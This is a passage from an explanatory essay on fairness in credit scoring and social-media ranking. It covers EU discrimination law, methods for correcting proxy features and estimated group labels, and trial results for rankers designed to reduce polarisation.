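European law uses the terms *direct* and *indirect* discrimination for roughly the same two categories, although Hellman notes that other countries separate them less sharply than the United States does. Under EU law, a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, regardless of intent, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. EU legislation on age discrimination covers employment but not lending, so a challenge to the credit-history rule would have to rely on national law.

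The 2015 *CHEZ* case before the EU's Court of Justice shows how treating a neighbourhood differently can be direct or indirect discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters high on poles, out of reach, in a mostly Roma district, but at an accessible height elsewhere. The court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had acted for reasons related to the residents' ethnic origin. Otherwise, it could be indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it. The court also held that the law protected the complainant, who ran a shop in the district but was not Roma. This matters for proxies because a model that penalises a neighbourhood also penalises residents outside the ethnic group.

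Companies often need data on a protected attribute to test whether their models discriminate, but European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include most credit scoring of individuals. They may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary, other data would not suffice, and they follow safeguards such as deleting the data afterwards. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to developers of other AI systems and to companies that use AI systems. Age does not count as sensitive data, so a lender does not need the exception to test whether its credit-history rule disadvantages young people.

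## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

A lender whose credit-history feature reveals applicants' ages could cap the recorded length at ten years instead of deleting the feature. A 35-year history, which nobody under 50 can have, would then look the same as a 12-year one, but the lender could still tell new borrowers from established ones. The cap does not help a 22-year-old, whose short history reveals as much as before. Changes like this limit what a feature reveals about a group, but they cannot fix a poor target such as engagement, which developers have to replace or combine with something else.

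### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Nirek Sharma generalises the cap with an *adjuster*, a small model that corrects a flagged feature separately for each person:

adjusted feature = original feature + correction

The adjuster calculates the correction from the person's other features, each of which must have passed Sharma's proxy test. Training looks for corrections that minimise

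(proxy capacity of the adjusted feature)² + λ × (average squared correction)

Proxy capacity here is the group's share of the people in the feature's most revealing region. The second term keeps the corrections small so that the feature stays useful, and λ sets the weight of this term. Training improves a model in small steps, but each person is either inside or outside a region, so a small correction usually leaves the group's share unchanged. Sharma therefore lets each person count partly towards several neighbouring regions, and replaces the maximum over regions with a smooth approximation. The adjuster needs data on group membership only during training. After that, the lender's model receives the adjusted feature and the other features, but not the original feature or group membership.

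Sharma tried this on Folktables census records from California, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. The proxy test flagged education, because people in the census category "some other race" made up about 29% of those without a high-school diploma but 12% overall. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The table shows the results of using a neural-network adjuster instead.

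| Version of the education feature | Group's share of the most revealing region | AUC gained over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

The middle setting removes almost half of the group's share and keeps 77% of what education adds to the AUC. Random noise removes much less of the group's share and loses most of what education adds. But education was only a weak proxy here. Sharma set the required Bayes factor at 3. At 19, the value used in the Adult data, the threshold would have been 72% and education would have passed unchanged. In simulated data with stronger proxies, the flagged feature added 0.042 to 0.051 to the AUC when it predicted the outcome well, and the adjusted versions kept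 68% to 90% of that.

The adjuster may offer limited protection because it calculates its corrections from features that the lender's model also receives. A flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original feature. If an applicant's adjusted history is 14 years and the other features imply a correction of −6, the original must have been 20. The adjusted feature reveals less about the group on its own, but all the features together contain as much information about it as before. Sharma leaves that problem to separate checks for unequal outcomes. It is also unsettled whether US law permits developers to use group data this way, even if only during training.

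### Hiding the group or using it openly

Adversarial training addresses the combined information by training a model against a second network that learns to recover the group. It worked best when Yang and colleagues moved X-ray models to new hospitals, but it erased much of the scene in Meister and colleagues' photographs. Parikh and colleagues also found that removing too much information can make a model less fair. Even after adversarial training, a classifier stronger than the second network may still recover the group.

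If the label is biased, it can be better to use the protected attribute openly. In the dating-profile example from the first section, men overstated their height by 2 cm and women by 0.5 cm, so subtracting the right amount requires knowing the user's gender. Subtracting an average from everyone leaves women's heights too low and men's too high. The correction also requires an estimate of each group's error, which has to come from something other than the biased labels.

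Developers who have no such estimate sometimes require predictions to follow the same distribution in every group, a condition called *demographic parity*. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with the smallest increase in squared error. When the group is known, the method finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the prediction at that rank in each group, and averages those predictions, weighted by group size. If the median prediction is 60 in one group and 50 in another of equal size, people at either median get 55.

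Developers can also stop part of the way:

new prediction = (1 − α) × equalised prediction + α × original prediction

where α = pq / (pq + λ), p and q are the two groups' shares of the population, and λ sets how heavily the method penalises inequality. With equal groups, pq is 0.25. If λ is also 0.25, α is 0.5 and the two medians move to 57.5 and 52.5. This version moves everyone by a proportion of the gap. Another version counts how many people still receive unequal predictions, however large the gaps. It gives two people at matching positions the same prediction if the gap between them is small enough, and otherwise leaves both alone. The people facing the largest gaps then get no help, so the choice between the penalties is partly an ethical one.

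Equal distributions make sense if the original difference comes from errors in the label. If true outcomes differ between the groups, equalising the predictions adds errors, as in the breast cancer example. The method also gives two people with identical features different predictions because of their group. US lenders may not do this on the basis of race or sex.

### Working without data on the group

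Even if the law allowed such a correction, many companies could not apply it, because US lending rules and European privacy law restrict collecting the data it needs. People also withhold information, as Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*. Someone applying for a job in a field dominated by the other sex may withhold their gender for fear of discrimination.

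Some methods improve results for whichever people the model serves worst, without using group labels. Wang, Yin and colleagues warn in their survey that these people may just be the cases the model gets wrong, rather than members of a disadvantaged community. Focusing on them can also make a method very sensitive to outliers. More commonly, methods estimate each person's group from other information, as BISG does with surnames and addresses, and apply the correction to the estimate.

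### Fair to estimated groups, unfair to real ones

Generali Lince and colleagues prove that a model can treat estimated groups identically and still treat the real groups differently. Their counterexample has two groups of equal size, A and B, with scores from 0 to 1. In group A, 80% of people score between 0 and 0.5, and 20% between 0.75 and 1. In group B, 60% score between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40% between 0.75 and 1. Scores are spread evenly within each range.

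A program predicts each person's more likely group from their score. It predicts A for scores up to 0.5 and B for higher scores. Most of these predictions are right, but it wrongly assigns the fifth of group A with scores above 0.5 to B.

The estimated members of A now have scores spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and the estimated members of B from 0.5 to 1. The best correction adds 0.3 to the first set of scores and subtracts 0.2 from the second, so both run evenly from 0.3 to 0.8. The model is then perfectly fair by estimated group, but 40% of the real members of A and 60% of the real members of B end up in the lower half of the range.

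Suppose that each group has 1,000 people and that a lender approves the half of all applicants with the highest scores.

| Real group | Estimated group | People | Approved before correction | Approved after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 800 | 0 | 400 |
| A | B | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| B | B | 1,000 | 800 | 400 |

The correction raises the lender's approval rate for group A from 20% to 60% and lowers the rate for group B from 80% to 40%. This reverses the gap, but an auditor who uses the same estimates will see a 50% approval rate in both groups.

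The problem arises because the 200 people whom the program misclassifies all have high scores, which makes the estimated group B look more successful than the real one and the estimated group A less successful. Such mistakes are likely in practice because the features that predict an outcome often also help to predict the group. Generali Lince and colleagues also show that a correction built on real groups can fail when a company later applies it to estimated ones. In their second example, doing so puts 25% of one group and 50% of the other in the upper half of the scores.

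A better method uses the probability of group membership instead of a single guess. The more strongly a person's features indicate their group, the more it adjusts their prediction. On records of 20,649 American law students and 1,994 communities, this matched or beat the existing methods that Generali Lince and colleagues tested, and came close to the results of a model given the real groups. Correcting by guessed group did worse. FRAPPÉ, a method that trains a neural network to correct another model's predictions, lost accuracy as the researchers tightened the fairness requirement and still did not equalise the groups.

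To use the probabilistic method, developers must still know the real group of enough people to estimate the probabilities well. The method also relies on the features that leak membership, much like Meta's correction for housing ads. Meta's settlement measures racial balance with BISG estimates, so an ad can meet the limit for estimated race without meeting it for real race. Detecting this would require a sample of users who have stated their race.

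### Rankers designed to reduce hostility

Better targets are harder to find for social media feeds than for hospital risk scores. The hospital score improved when its developers added predicted health to the label, because medical records contain some direct evidence of illness. No platform has a comparable record of whether a post was good for the person who read it. Researchers have tested several substitutes for engagement, and the effects so far have been small.

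The largest trial ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through a US presidential election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. A browser extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items that each platform was about to show and sent them to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts. The five rankers worked as follows:

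- *Uprank Bridging* raised posts and comments that a Google classifier rated highly for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced them with posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
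- *Add News* inserted articles on subjects that interested the user, from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

Across all five alternative feeds, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with the control group. If the index follows a bell curve, a random person with an alternative feed would be less polarised than a random person with the normal one about 50.8% of the time. On a 100-point scale of warmth, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 points, as they became warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over the past four decades, so the change reverses about two and a half years of growth.

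The result was only just statistically significant (p < 0.05), and polarisation was one of ten main outcomes. If none of ten independent outcomes had changed, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass that test. But the effect is probably real, though small. The estimated effect was in the same direction for all five rankers, and the researchers had chosen in advance to combine them. Piccardi and colleagues had also found a similar reduction, of 2.1 points, when they moved hostile posts on X.

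The trial found no significant change in support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or well-being. Knowledge of the news did not change significantly either, even with the ranker that added news.

User experience became slightly worse. An index based on four questions about recent experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. *Add News* (−0.068) and *Challenging Stereotypes* (−0.064) accounted for most of this. Both showed people posts from accounts they had not chosen to follow, and *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts they might have valued. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the best combination of effects in this trial, because it reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, about as much as *Add News* (0.044), without a significant loss in experience.

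Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current ranking does not always maximise the time people spend there, and that a change can sometimes help both society and the business. The rise on X supports this, but the claim in the trial's subtitle that polarisation can be reduced "without sacrificing engagement" is too strong for Facebook and Reddit.

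The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the normal ranking on their phones, which probably weakened the effects. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform changed everyone's feed, because authors would write more constructive posts to reach an audience. Authors might equally learn to write hostile posts in a style that the classifier rates as thoughtful. A trial in which authors don't know about the ranker cannot show which would happen.

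The classifiers' scores can also carry information about dialect, which Wang, Yin and colleagues note may be the most important attribute to examine when auditing a classifier for toxic language. A ranker that lowers "toxic" posts could therefore lower harmless posts by people who write in a particular dialect. The trial's main outcomes measure effects on the people who read the feeds, so they would not reveal harm to authors whose posts lost readers.

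### Giving extreme users less weight

A small number of very active people produce a disproportionate share of engagement data. Suppose 10 of a platform's 100 users each react to 20 posts a day and the other 90 each react to one. The active 10% then supply 200 of the 290 reactions, or 69%. If their views are also more extreme, posts that suit them will look more popular than they are. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, a 2025 experiment with ranked news, found that people with more extreme views engaged more actively. Rankings that rewarded engagement and matched readers' views raised clicks on extreme content by about 20%.

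The Bluesky trial around the 2024 election, in which an engagement-based feed increased moral outrage, also tested a "diversified extremity" feed to try to correct this. It ranks posts by unusually frequent posters lower, and makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that users of this feed saw less toxic and morally outraged content than users of the engagement-based feed. They also judged more accurately how inappropriate other people find toxic posts, and they enjoyed Bluesky more after the election.

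The lower exposure mainly confirms that the ranker worked as designed. The findings on enjoyment and accuracy are more informative, because the ranker did not select posts for either. They suggest that people don't necessarily enjoy a feed less when it contains fewer of the kind of posts they tend to click on. The engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so replacing it on Bluesky might not reduce activity much.

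However, the university's account does not give the size of these benefits, and the new feed changed three things at once, so the trial cannot show which of them mattered. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to other platforms. The correction itself relies on a proxy, frequent posting, which is only a rough sign of extreme views. A local reporter covering a flood may post as often as a partisan, so a ranker that demotes all frequent posters would demote the reporter too.

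### Ranking by what users ask for

The system in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, mentioned earlier, ranks posts by the values that each user chooses. The language model GPT-4o rates each post from 0 to 6 for each of 19 values. Users give each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is

score = sum of (weight × rating) over all 19 values

If a user gives caring a weight of 1 and achievement a weight of −0.5, a post rated 5 for caring and 2 for achievement scores 5 − 1 = 4. The system sorts posts by this score and keeps tied posts in their original order.

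The researchers showed people two versions of their own X feed, one ranked by values and one by X, and asked which was ranked by values. In the first experiment, the system ranked each feed by one value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. The 141 participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people chose how much weight each value got. Those who changed one weight identified their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who changed several. A feed that balances many values may be closer to what a person wants, but it is harder for that person to check.

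These experiments show that people can recognise a feed built on their values, but not that they prefer it, would keep using it or would spend less time on the platform. The value-based order was almost unrelated to X's order, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, so engagement could rise or fall substantially.

Using a language model as the judge introduces another proxy. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on average, slightly less than a single human rater's did (1.07). That is a good result, but an average can hide larger errors for particular groups. If the model tends to miss expressions of tradition or caring in one community's way of writing, it will rank that community's posts lower for everyone who asks to see more of those values. Engagement also still affects which posts people see, because the experiments only reordered posts that X's own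 algorithm had already selected.

Weights describe what people want only crudely, and people often struggle to write a better description. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested whether an interview helps. They asked 400 people to describe a feed they wanted. Half then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, its subjects and the kinds of post to include or avoid. The other half wrote a second description with more detailed instructions. The system built a feed from each description using a fixed collection of Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds.

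Among those who had an interview, 48% preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the one from their first description, and 23% had no preference. The gap was smaller with written instructions, where 33% preferred the second feed and 28% the first. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. The trial compared interview feeds with feeds from users' own first descriptions, so it does not show that people prefer interview feeds to engagement-based ones.

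The main drawback was less variety, and several people who preferred their first feed called the interview version repetitive. Interviews can also lead people to add preferences that dilute the most important one. One participant who wanted posts about *Star Wars* got fewer of them after the interview, because few available posts also met all the other requirements. The interview also seems to have made people harder to please, since people who were interviewed gave lower ratings even to the feed built from their first description. Popowski and colleagues measured a single session, so they couldn't tell whether a feed built this way still suits its user a month later.

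A platform can ask less of its users by surveying a few of them and predicting how the rest would answer, as several large platforms already do. But the people who answer may be unusual. Suppose that half of a platform's users are under 30, and that 1% of them answer a survey, compared with 3% of older users. Older users then supply three-quarters of the answers. If the model's features reveal age, the model can still learn what each age group wants, so a leaky feature is useful here. But the model cannot correct for differences between people who answer and otherwise similar people who never do, because it has no answers from the second group.

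Ranking a feed by what people say they want doesn't guarantee that it will be less divisive either, even if their answers are accurate. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets this way, the feed became calmer but favoured each person's own political side more.

### Would a platform adopt these rankers?

Platforms have the strongest reason to adopt these corrections when the current ranking fails to serve even their own interests. Time on X rose in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, and people on Bluesky enjoyed the less extreme feed more. A platform can also test a new ranker on a small share of its users and keep it only if they return as often as before.

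Platforms have a financial reason not to change their rankings, because most sell advertising and small losses of attention add up. When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, people spent less time there and moved some of that time to other social media. If only one company changes its ranking, it may therefore lose users' time to its competitors, while everyone benefits from a less hostile public. Jason Burton, whose team found that alternative algorithms can help people form more accurate beliefs, says in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users* that platforms may hesitate to adopt a ranker that threatens their business model. He and his colleagues suggest that regulation may therefore be necessary.

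Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on *profiling*, the automated use of personal data to predict, for example, a person's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of posts from the accounts someone follows can meet this requirement.

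The duty addresses a feed's inputs rather than its target. A feed that shows everyone the posts with the most replies does not need to profile its readers, but it still rewards engagement and gives the most active users the most influence. The duty also helps only people who choose the alternative, and for some of them switching may come too late. When Gauthier and colleagues switched X's algorithm off, political opinions did not move back.

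Articles 34 and 35 of the same act address the problem more directly. They require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create for matters such as elections and public debate, if necessary by changing their recommender systems. They do not prescribe what a feed should promote instead. A regulator who wanted to require a particular ranker would have to show that it reduces a specific risk, and in the best trial so far, polarisation changed by less than a thirtieth of a standard deviation.
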